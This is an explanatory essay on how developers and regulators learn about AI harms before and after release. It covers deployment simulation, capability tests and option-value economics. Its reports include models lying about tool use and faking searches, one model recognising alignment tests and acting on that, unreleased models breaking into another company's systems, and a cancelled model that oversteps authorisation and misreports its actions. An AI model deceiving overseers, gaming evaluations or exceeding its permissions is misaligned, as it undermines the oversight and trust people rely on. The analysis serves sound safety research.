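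AI companies hold the best records of how people use their models. Outside researchers have to ask volunteers for their data, and in the follow-up to the trial only 326 people shared theirs. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its 2026 misuse report covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often misuse occurs. Companies also delete records, often for good reasons. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can spot patterns of misuse that a check of single requests would miss, then deletes them unless an investigation or a legal obligation requires otherwise. Thirty days is long enough to catch many hackers but too short to study a harm that takes a year to develop. Microsoft removed Fable 5 from its own staff's menu of models because the 30-day rule conflicted with its policy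 of keeping no data. Monitoring makes it possible to learn more from use, but it reduces privacy and can put off some users.

Outsiders may not know when a product has changed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave too little detail in the release notes. A psychologist tracking ChatGPT users that week would have had no reason to suspect that the model had begun to encourage their worst impulses. OpenAI chose to publish a full account a week after the rollout and to promise that it would announce even subtle changes in future. Some newer laws require developers to report serious incidents, but a slight rise in loneliness among millions of people would hardly count as one, and there would be no specific date to report.

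## What can be learned without public release

A developer that withholds a model from the public gives up evidence about how people would have used it and what would have gone wrong. The third premise is that no other evidence can make up for this loss. This premise fails for some risks, because developers can measure a model's abilities, run controlled trials with volunteers and forecast many of its faults before release. It is much stronger for harms that depend on new uses, determined attackers or mass adoption.

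### Tests of ability

The simplest substitute for release is to test whether a model can solve difficult problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it tested the model's hacking skills with automated problems and expert assessments. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attack code for known software flaws. A model can get a perfect score because the answers were in its training data, so OpenAI also built an internal version.

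OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the one above "High". The company's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the launch. Public use would have been a poor way to discover this hazard, since the first sign might have been a break-in.

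Such tests measure the hazard but not the risk, which also depends on who would try to misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them.

### A trial of AI help in the biology laboratory

By 2025 AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the fear that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

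The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. Their five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The trial measured what the AI models could contribute without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each had come from.

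The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps. About 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

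Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. It suggested that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

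The result doesn't cover everyone who might misuse a model. A trained biologist might get more out of the same answers, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. The result also dates quickly. The last session was in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case for later models.

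Even so, public use would have been a worse source of evidence on this question. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about whether AI makes them easier, and waiting for an attack to learn more would be unacceptable. A company that monitors its accounts may see someone ask suspicious questions, but it can't see whether that person's lab work succeeds. The trial also had a comparison group, without which an AI user's success might have been wrongly credited to the AI. It also showed that written tests can overstate how useful a model is to a novice. A developer could run the same kind of trial on a model that it has not released.

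### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Forecasting how often a chatbot will mislead people in everyday use is a different problem, because the developer needs questions like those that real users ask. Staff write many test questions themselves or pick them because they are hard, so the failure rate in a test may be nothing like the rate that users will meet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take their questions from earlier releases. They work at OpenAI, which calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

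1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another AI model check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
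5. After the release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The team tried this on successive versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One kind is lying about tools, such as inventing a search result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for its successor, GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 207. A developer with that forecast would know before launch to expect the rate to roughly triple.

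The simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's usual test, built from old messages that had caused earlier models to make mistakes, was right in 7 of the 13 (54 percent). Each case involved a type of banned content, such as hate or sexual material, whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. When smaller changes are included, the simulation's lead is much narrower, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 of 27 for the usual test.

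OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of exact rates were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7, though some errors were far larger. Overall, the simulation was no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 problems whose rates changed most. Developers need to know about those changes, and they can't learn of them by assuming that rates will stay the same.

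The evidence also falls short of a true forecast. Williams and colleagues made their GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 predictions in retrospect. They registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and replaced them in April 2026, after the release but before looking at the results. The original predictions had not beaten OpenAI's usual test by a statistically significant margin.

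The audit for unlisted problems had one success. GPT-5.1 had a habit, which the team named "calculator hacking", of using its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The audit found this when the team later simulated the model's launch, so running it before the real launch would have caught the habit before any user met it. This was a fairly easy test because the habit was common. It was also the only new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in the period. The simulation then underestimated the same habit in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

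OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure problems that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The team's threshold was higher, roughly 1 in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the audit has to notice without knowing what to look for. If 800 million people each received one reply a week, a fault that affected 1 in 200,000 replies would still occur 4,000 times a week.

The method may also be weaker on harms that build up over a long exchange. It can start from a long conversation, but it generates only one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, the team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But one of the problems the method underestimated was emotional reliance, in which a chatbot encourages a user to depend on it. The simulation forecast that the rate for GPT-5.4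 would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 32.1. Simulating only one reply may not have caused that error, but the harm is close to the one described in the lawsuits over long conversations.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Researchers collected WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models in return for consent to publish their conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public conversations, Williams and colleagues also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is accurate enough to alert an auditor to a large problem but not to decide close cases.

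Deployment simulation therefore counts against the third premise when a developer is deciding whether to release one more model. OpenAI could have held back GPT-5.4 and still learned a good deal about its everyday faults, because people were already talking to GPT-5.2. But the method needs conversations from earlier releases. If a government had banned chatbots from the start, there would have been none to replay, and even WildChat exists only because people were allowed to use ChatGPT. The developer also has to release the new model eventually to check its forecasts, which is how OpenAI discovered the 21-fold error.

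A long pause would also make the material out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the models while they were in use may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations, and warn that their results don't cover a sudden jump in a model's abilities, since people ask a more capable model for different things.

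### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in real use, and current models are very good at recognizing conventional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 99 to 100 percent of the conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones.

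A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In about 27 percent of cases in tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably undergoing an alignment test. It did so in about 0.02 percent of real conversations. This reasoning was also more likely to influence the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment, so a good score on such a test may partly measure how well the model recognises that it is being tested.

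Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem because real people wrote them. But the grader often has to read a model's written reasoning to decide whether the model deceived someone, and a later model might leave out or disguise the relevant steps.

AI agents, which use tools and act on computer systems, are harder to test realistically. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would make the test realistic but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second AI model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it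 chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the original session and code, the rate was only 11.6 percent.

Keeping a model from the public removes the risk from public use, but testing it can still do harm if it gets out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that one model that played a key role was unreleased and that OpenAI has never publicly named it. OpenAI has since deactivated that model and is isolating its test environments more strictly to keep models from escaping into other companies' systems. Stricter isolation may make a test less like real use and therefore easier for a model to recognise.

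### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release in late September because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the combination of greater deception and a greater tendency to overstep as potentially dangerous. An agent that exceeds its instructions does more damage if it also hides having done so.

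OpenAI learned this without any member of the public having to suffer harm. This time it acted on the bad results, whereas in 2025 it had released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. A model that detects that it is being tested has a reason to behave well, so misbehaviour in a test is usually more convincing evidence than good behaviour, unless the model treats the test as a game with nothing at stake.

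The tests let OpenAI compare the model with the previous one, but they did not give an estimate of harm. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supports the decision but notes that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. There is also no obvious point at which a model oversteps too much. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A model that stops to ask permission at every obstacle is safe but not very useful. Where to draw the line depends partly on what customers, who never got to try the model, want done and can tolerate.

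Cancelling a release also makes it harder to find out whether the tests were right. Users would have discovered problems that the tests missed, but nobody will know whether the tests were too strict and GPT-6.1 Astra would have worked well for nearly everyone. Developers that rely on tests are therefore more likely to learn that they were too lenient than that they were too cautious. OpenAI can reduce this bias by checking the same tests against the record of GPT-6 Astra, which is in public use, but that evidence also depends on a release.

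Another danger is that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause, as Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned in the same set of reactions. He wants evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The developer can get some of this evidence without release by writing new tests and keeping them out of training. Barez also called for independent oversight of such decisions, and Jackson argues that a private company should not make them.

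### Uses nobody foresaw and effects of scale

Before release, a developer can test a model in situations that testers think of and replay users' conversations with earlier models. Neither method covers what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. If a new model is the first that can manage someone's bank account, for example, old conversations contain few requests to do so, and the developer has to guess what customers will ask and what fraudsters will try.

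Replaying conversations also doesn't show how fraudsters and other attackers keep trying after a refusal, because each replay stops after one reply. People paid to attack a model before release show some of this persistence, as they did with Claude Fable 5, but they work for a limited time and with a contractor's motives.

Some effects of an AI system occur only when many people use it. A developer can test whether a model writes good job applications, but the test won't show how employers respond when every applicant uses the same model. They may stop reading applications or hire more through personal contacts, which would hurt people who never used the model. A test on one applicant therefore predicts the result less accurately as more applicants use the model.

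Researchers can learn about some effects of scale without a public release, including how agents behave in groups. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that testing each agent alone does not always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A small disregard for limits could grow as agents interact and become harder for people to notice or stop. His point comes from research on groups of agents, which did not require a public release. Researchers can put thousands of agents in a simulated market or office, but they can learn much less this way about outcomes that depend on how people, firms and governments adapt to those agents.

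More testing is unlikely to close this gap, but giving some whole groups access to a system before other groups, or running a limited trial under a regulator's supervision, could narrow it without a full public release.

The table sets out which evidence can reveal each kind of risk, and what would remain unknown without wider use.

| Kind of risk | Evidence available without public release | What it leaves unknown |
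|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws | Tests of ability and assessments by experts | Who would use the ability, and whether they would succeed |
| Help for an untrained attacker | Randomised trials with volunteers and harmless stand-ins | Help for skilled or well-funded attackers; the effect of newer models |
| Common faults in everyday conversation | Deployment simulation, if an earlier model is in use | Faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages; the effect of new habits |
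| Rare faults with severe results | Searches by testers for the conditions that trigger them | How often those conditions arise in ordinary use |
| Deception and unauthorised action by agents | Tests in isolated environments; replayed tasks with simulated tools | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or once the model knows it is not in a test |
| Misuse by attackers who adapt | Paid attempts to break the safeguards | Methods that attackers develop over months, which account monitoring may reveal |
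| Slow harm to users, such as dependence | Trials and long-term studies of people who use existing products | Effects of features that no existing product has |
| Effects of mass adoption | Simulations with many agents; studies of earlier technologies | How people and institutions adapt, which requires use by whole groups |

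## How the source of learning changes the case for waiting

A regulator has a reason to delay deploying an AI system if they expect evidence about its risks to arrive even without deployment. If the evidence can come only from use, they learn nothing by waiting. Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite advice because they differ on where the evidence comes from. Both build on option value, a concept economists first developed for decisions about land.

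### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that permanently destroy a natural resource. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents their argument as a decision tree. An owner can develop a piece of wild land now or leave it alone. Leaving it wild may prove very valuable or nearly worthless, and she will find out which after the first period. If she has waited, she can use that information to decide whether to keep the land wild or develop it. If she has already developed it, the information is no use to her.

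Waiting is therefore worth more than the land yields in the meantime. Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value, or option value. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974. The result implies that people who expect to learn more should make fewer irreversible decisions now, even if they don't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system in full use brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful and also doing damage of 30 per period. Nobody can withdraw it after release, and benefits and damage count equally in both periods. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the system is harmful, even if it has not been released.

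- Releasing now brings average damage of 0.3 × 30 = 9 per period, so the average net gain is 10 − 9 = 1. Over two periods, that makes 2.
- Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In the second, the regulator releases the system only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

If no news were coming, a regulator who waited would release the system in the second period for an average gain of 1. With news, the average gain is 7, so the option value is 7 − 1 = 6. This equals the chance of harm times the net loss that the regulator avoids, 0.3 × (30 − 10). By waiting, the regulator gives up a first-period gain of only 1. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the same comparison to business investment, where a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected information is worth.

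The example assumes that the information will arrive. Mäler assumes this too, and explicitly excludes cases in which people's actions affect how much they learn.

### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very damaging uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so the technology should spread to sectors where it could do more damage.

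They illustrate this with an example in which the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, does damage equal to one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors that adopted the technology unable to switch back. The new technology raises annual growth from 2 percent to either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years with 2.6 percent growth and almost 60 years with 3.8 percent growth.

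In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Also, when most of the gains lie far in the future, a short delay gives up little by comparison. This result depends on the possible damage exceeding the technology's benefits. Where the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

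The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on how fast the evidence arrives. The illustration assumes that a harmful technology's harm takes 20 years on average to appear, so 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of harm only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 or 13 years. The illustration is therefore poor evidence for any particular length of delay, but it shows why a gradual start can be best.

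In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for hacking skills, which OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, but much less so for the effects of chatbots on loneliness. In their conclusion, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning, which might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Early adoption could also increase the risks.

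They also explain why companies left alone would move too fast. In the land-style example above, if the company bears only a third of the damage, 10 instead of 30, its average gain is 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 per period. Releasing now is then worth 14 to the company and waiting only 7, while for society the figures are still 2 and 7. A company can therefore rush a release even if it fully understands the risks.

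### If knowledge comes only from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replaces the assumption that evidence arrives by itself. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods and five main quantities:

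- *x* is the rate of adoption in the first period, from 0 for no use to 1 for full use.
- *b* is the benefit per period at full use.
- *d* is the damage per period at full use if the technology is harmful. It is larger than *b*, so nobody would want to keep using a technology known to be harmful.
- μ is the probability, before anyone has used the technology, that it is harmful.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 in the second period. It is 1 in the worked example.

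If the technology is harmful, the chance that first-period use reveals this is equal to *x*. Half of full use gives an even chance, and full use gives certainty. If no harm appears, the regulator lowers the probability of harm by Bayes' rule, from μ to

μ̃ = μ(1 − *x*) / [μ(1 − *x*) + (1 − μ)].

With μ = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, μ̃ is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. With *x* = 0, μ̃ is still 0.3, because a period without use provides no new information.

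Now take the same AI system, again with an irreversible release, but assume that only use can reveal the truth. Waiting is worth just 1, since the regulator reaches the second period knowing no more than before and releases the system for its average gain. A full release is still worth 2. It reveals everything, but too late to act on. A partial release to a share *x* does better, and its value has three parts:

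1. In the first period, the average gain is *x* × 1 = *x*.
2. With probability 0.3*x*, use reveals that the system is harmful. The regulator stops the expansion but cannot withdraw the share already in use, which loses 20*x* in the second period. On average, this costs 0.3*x* × 20*x* = 6*x*².
3. If no harm appears, the regulator releases the system to everyone. It is harmless with probability 0.7, which adds 7 on average, and harmful but undetected with probability 0.3(1 − *x*), which costs 6(1 − *x*). Together these come to 1 + 6*x*.

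The total, 1 + 7*x* − 6*x*², peaks at about 3.04 when *x* = 7/12, or about 58 percent. A smaller release would provide less information, and a larger one would leave more people stuck with a harmful system.

If the regulator can withdraw the system, releasing it to everyone is clearly best. The first period brings an average gain of 1 and reveals whether the system is harmless. In the second, the regulator keeps the system in use only if it is harmless, which brings an average gain of 7. The total is 8, compared with 1 for waiting. If the truth instead emerged with time, even without a release, an immediate release would still be worth 8 but waiting would be worth 7, so a delay would lose only 1.

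### When an expected loss is worth taking

So far the system's expected benefit has exceeded its expected damage. If the probability of harm is 0.4, average damage rises to 12 and the first period brings an expected loss of 2. A regulator who looked only at that period would refuse the release. But if the release is reversible and use reveals whether the system is harmful, the system stays in use only if it proves harmless. That has probability 0.6 and adds an expected 6 in the second period. The total is −2 + 6 = 4, while refusing is worth 0.

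This is the model's strongest case for releasing something that looks harmful, and it depends on having no other source of evidence. If the regulator could learn the truth over time without a release, it could wait, avoid the first-period loss and collect the full 6.

A small trial doesn't help here either. Suppose 10 percent of people use the system and no harm appears. The probability of harm falls only to 0.36 / 0.96 = 0.375, so average damage is still 11.25 and the regulator still refuses, despite the trial's expected loss of 0.2. On Gans's assumptions, at least a quarter of people must use the system before an absence of harm can change the regulator's decision, and more than a third before the release produces a net gain on average.

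The highest probability of harm at which a reversible release is worthwhile follows from its value:

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

The first two terms are the average result of the first period, and the last is the discounted gain from keeping a harmless system. Setting the whole expression to zero or more and collecting the terms in μ gives

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

In the example, the limit is 20/40, or 50 percent. Gans's preprint of January 2024 has a minus sign in the denominator, *d* − δ*b*, which must be a slip because it contradicts his own payoff. With the minus sign, the limit would be 20/20 = 1, and a regulator should release even a system almost certain to be harmful. But releasing a system with a 60 percent probability of being harmful would lose 4 on average.

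The preprint's formula for an irreversible release also needs correcting. The value of releasing to a share *x* is

(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

Setting its slope to zero gives the best share,

*x* = [*b* − μ*d* + δμ(*d* − *b*)] / [2δμ(*d* − *b*)],

which is 7/12 in the example. The preprint has a different numerator and would give 8/12. That makes little difference here, since a release of two thirds is worth 3.00 instead of 3.04. The preprint's upper limit matters more. It implies that some irreversible release is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 43 percent, but by the payoff above the value turns negative at about 38 percent. At 40 percent, the preprint's formula recommends releasing to a quarter of people, which would lose 1 on average. These corrections leave the general pattern of Gans's results intact.

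### How learning changes the first release

Gans sums up that pattern in a table comparing a regulator who can learn with one who never will. A regulator is optimistic if, without any learning, the expected benefits of release outweigh its expected harms. In the example, this means the regulator puts the probability of harm below one third, while a pessimistic regulator puts it higher.

| Source of learning | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
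|---|---|---|
| Use | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic; accelerate if pessimistic |
| Time or laboratory work | Same | Delay if optimistic; same if pessimistic |

"Accelerate" means that learning raises the return to each extra unit of early use, but a higher return doesn't always change the regulator's decision. An optimistic regulator would release a reversible system to everyone even without learning. If the system is irreversible, the prospect of learning either makes an optimistic regulator more cautious or leaves the decision unchanged. In the example, it lowers the best release from 100 to 58 percent of people.

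In this model, learning from use increases the first release only for regulators who would otherwise refuse, and if the system is irreversible, only for those who are mildly pessimistic. At a 35 percent probability of harm, the best choice is to release an irreversible system to about 46 percent of people, which is worth about 1. At 40 percent, it is best not to release the system at all. This result is narrower than the general advice to release early and learn, and it applies best to a doubtful system that the developer can withdraw.

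### Tests and small trials

In practice, regulators can usually draw on both evidence that arrives without use and evidence that comes only from use. Suppose that release is irreversible, μ is again 0.3, and laboratory tests during the first period would expose a harmful system half the time, independently of what users discover. The best initial release then falls from 58 percent to about 17 percent, worth about 4.1. If the tests would catch more than seven in twelve harmful systems, the best choice is to wait for the results. Better testing can therefore strengthen the case for delay, provided that someone does the testing during the delay. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* makes this point in its summary of Gans's work: "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms".

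People can also learn much more from a small trial than Gans's rule allows. Suppose that releasing a system to 10 percent of people reveals whether it is harmful, but nobody can withdraw it from them. The first period brings an average gain of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In the second, a harmless system goes to everyone, which adds an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A harmful one stays with the first 10 percent, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6. The total is 0.1 + 7 − 0.6 = 6.5.

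Gans's rule makes the chance of discovery proportional to use, so the same 10 percent release would have just a 10 percent chance of exposing a harmful system and would be worth only 1.64. For many harms, though, the chance of discovery rises steeply at first and then levels off. By the rule of three, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users is enough to reveal a rare but unmistakable injury. For such a harm, a small trial provides most of the benefit of learning from use while exposing few people. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself calls for more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles design a two-stage approval rule around such trials.

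Small trials work less well for harms that depend on how society responds. Gans notes that laboratory work may identify only direct effects, not those that appear after people adjust. In his example, generative AI in education could make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but later offer them new, personalised ways to learn. A short study might therefore make a useful product look harmful. Conversely, a social media algorithm could look harmless in a short study but change behaviour once it is widely used.

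### Why the prospect of learning does not always favour caution

Even if evidence arrives by itself, expecting it doesn't always justify doing less now. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of a project. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the result can fail when a decision maker chooses how much to do and the benefits are not proportional.

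Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss an example from Epstein in which a firm buys machines before it knows its product's price and hires workers after it finds out. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price buys fewer machines and relies on hiring. If they can't, the firm may buy more machines, because without them it could not take advantage of a high price. An early AI release might resemble those machines if it built up the monitoring staff and reporting channels that a regulator would need to use later evidence.

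Epstein's general test depends on how the value of doing slightly more now changes with the decision maker's beliefs. Expecting better information later favours doing less now if this marginal value is a concave function of the probabilities (its graph bends downwards), and doing more now if it is convex (its graph bends upwards).

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a second reason for doubt. They consider a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. Future knowledge will help people avoid the worst outcomes, so they have less need to hold back now as insurance, even though one might expect them to consume less until they know.

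Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *u* be the satisfaction a person gets from consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by −*u*″/*u*′, and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, by −*u*‴/*u*″. Gollier and colleagues found that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of learning favours early caution if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common formula for *u*, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption *c*, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition holds when γ < 1. Economists often assume a γ above 1, in which case scientific progress would be a reason to consume more now.

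Narain and colleagues think these exceptions matter less than they seem. They show that the condition from Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary for the usual result, and argue that the two real exceptions they find are special cases, probably of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the usual result holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. This condition is natural when everyone receives the information, but in Gans's model a regulator who keeps complete flexibility by refusing all use gets no information.

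For AI, this literature mostly concerns the size of a release. If the choice is all or nothing and the evidence will come anyway, the original argument for waiting still holds. Gollier and Treich are more sceptical about precaution in general. They write that the advice to preserve flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis, because uncertainty also affects other choices, such as how much wealth to leave for the future.

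### How well the assumptions fit AI

Gans assumes that harm is proportional to use, so a release to a tenth of people does a tenth of the damage. This is reasonable for bad advice from a chatbot, but not for a system that could help one user make a biological weapon, since that user may be among the first tenth. If the 10 percent trial in the example did the full damage of 30 whenever the system was harmful, it would be worth −9.7 instead of 6.5. The harms of mass adoption, by contrast, barely appear in a small trial.

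He also assumes that harm, when it appears, is unmistakable. Evidence about loneliness is much less clear, even after years of wide use. The reversible release with a 40 percent probability of harm was worth 4, but it would be worth nothing on average if full use exposed a harmful system only half the time. With a weaker signal, its average value would be negative. False alarms also reduce the value of release. With a 30 percent probability of harm, that value would fall from 8 to 6.6 if a regulator wrongly withdrew one in five harmless systems.

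The model applies less well to catastrophic losses. Gans mainly has in mind harms with some precedent, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. In a related model, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he finds that liability after the fact often works better than advance restrictions because it makes developers take potential harm into account. But he caps harm in that model at twice the value of a single step of innovation. A developer facing a much larger harm might go bankrupt before paying for it, which would weaken the incentive.

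If a catastrophe would cause damage of 1,000,000 and the benefit is still 10, the formula for a reversible release makes release worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from a new kind of AI system that precisely. The formula also counts only average gains and losses, and it assumes a second period in which people can use what they have learned, which human extinction would rule out. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also counts only averages, and they cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that attitudes to risk and the form of the damage greatly affect the trade-off.

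Preparing for harm can also make learning less valuable. If better defences cut the damage in the original example from 30 to 20, the value of a reversible release rises from 8 to 11, but the part due to learning falls from 6 to 3. Gans therefore treats preparation and learning as partial substitutes when evidence comes from use. A society that follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to build resilience has more reason to allow use and less need for the information that use provides.

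Finally, the reversible cases require a regulator who will withdraw a harmful system. Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.3 and that, if a system is shown to be harmful, the regulator withdraws it with probability *r*. Releasing now is then worth 2 + 6*r*, which ranges from 2 when *r* = 0, the same as an irreversible release, to 8 when *r* = 1. If time alone will reveal whether the system is harmful, and the regulator can reliably refuse a harmful system that is not yet in use, waiting is worth 7. Releasing now is better only if *r* is above 5/6. Many regulators would find that hard to promise, because refusing a new product is usually easier than taking away one that people rely on.

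Withdrawal may also be possible but costly. Mäler shows that when people can undo a decision at a cost, there is no general rule for whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower their initial commitment. If withdrawing the system in the example costs *c*, an immediate release is worth 8 − 0.3*c*. When the evidence will arrive even without a release, releasing immediately is better than waiting only if *c* is below about 3.3, a third of one period's benefit. Withdrawal can be difficult even when the technical step is easy. OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT's model in a day, but Acemoglu and Lensman note that it may be impossible to roll back ChatGPT's use in secondary schools, even after it becomes clear that it harms students' learning.

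## Which AI releases can be undone

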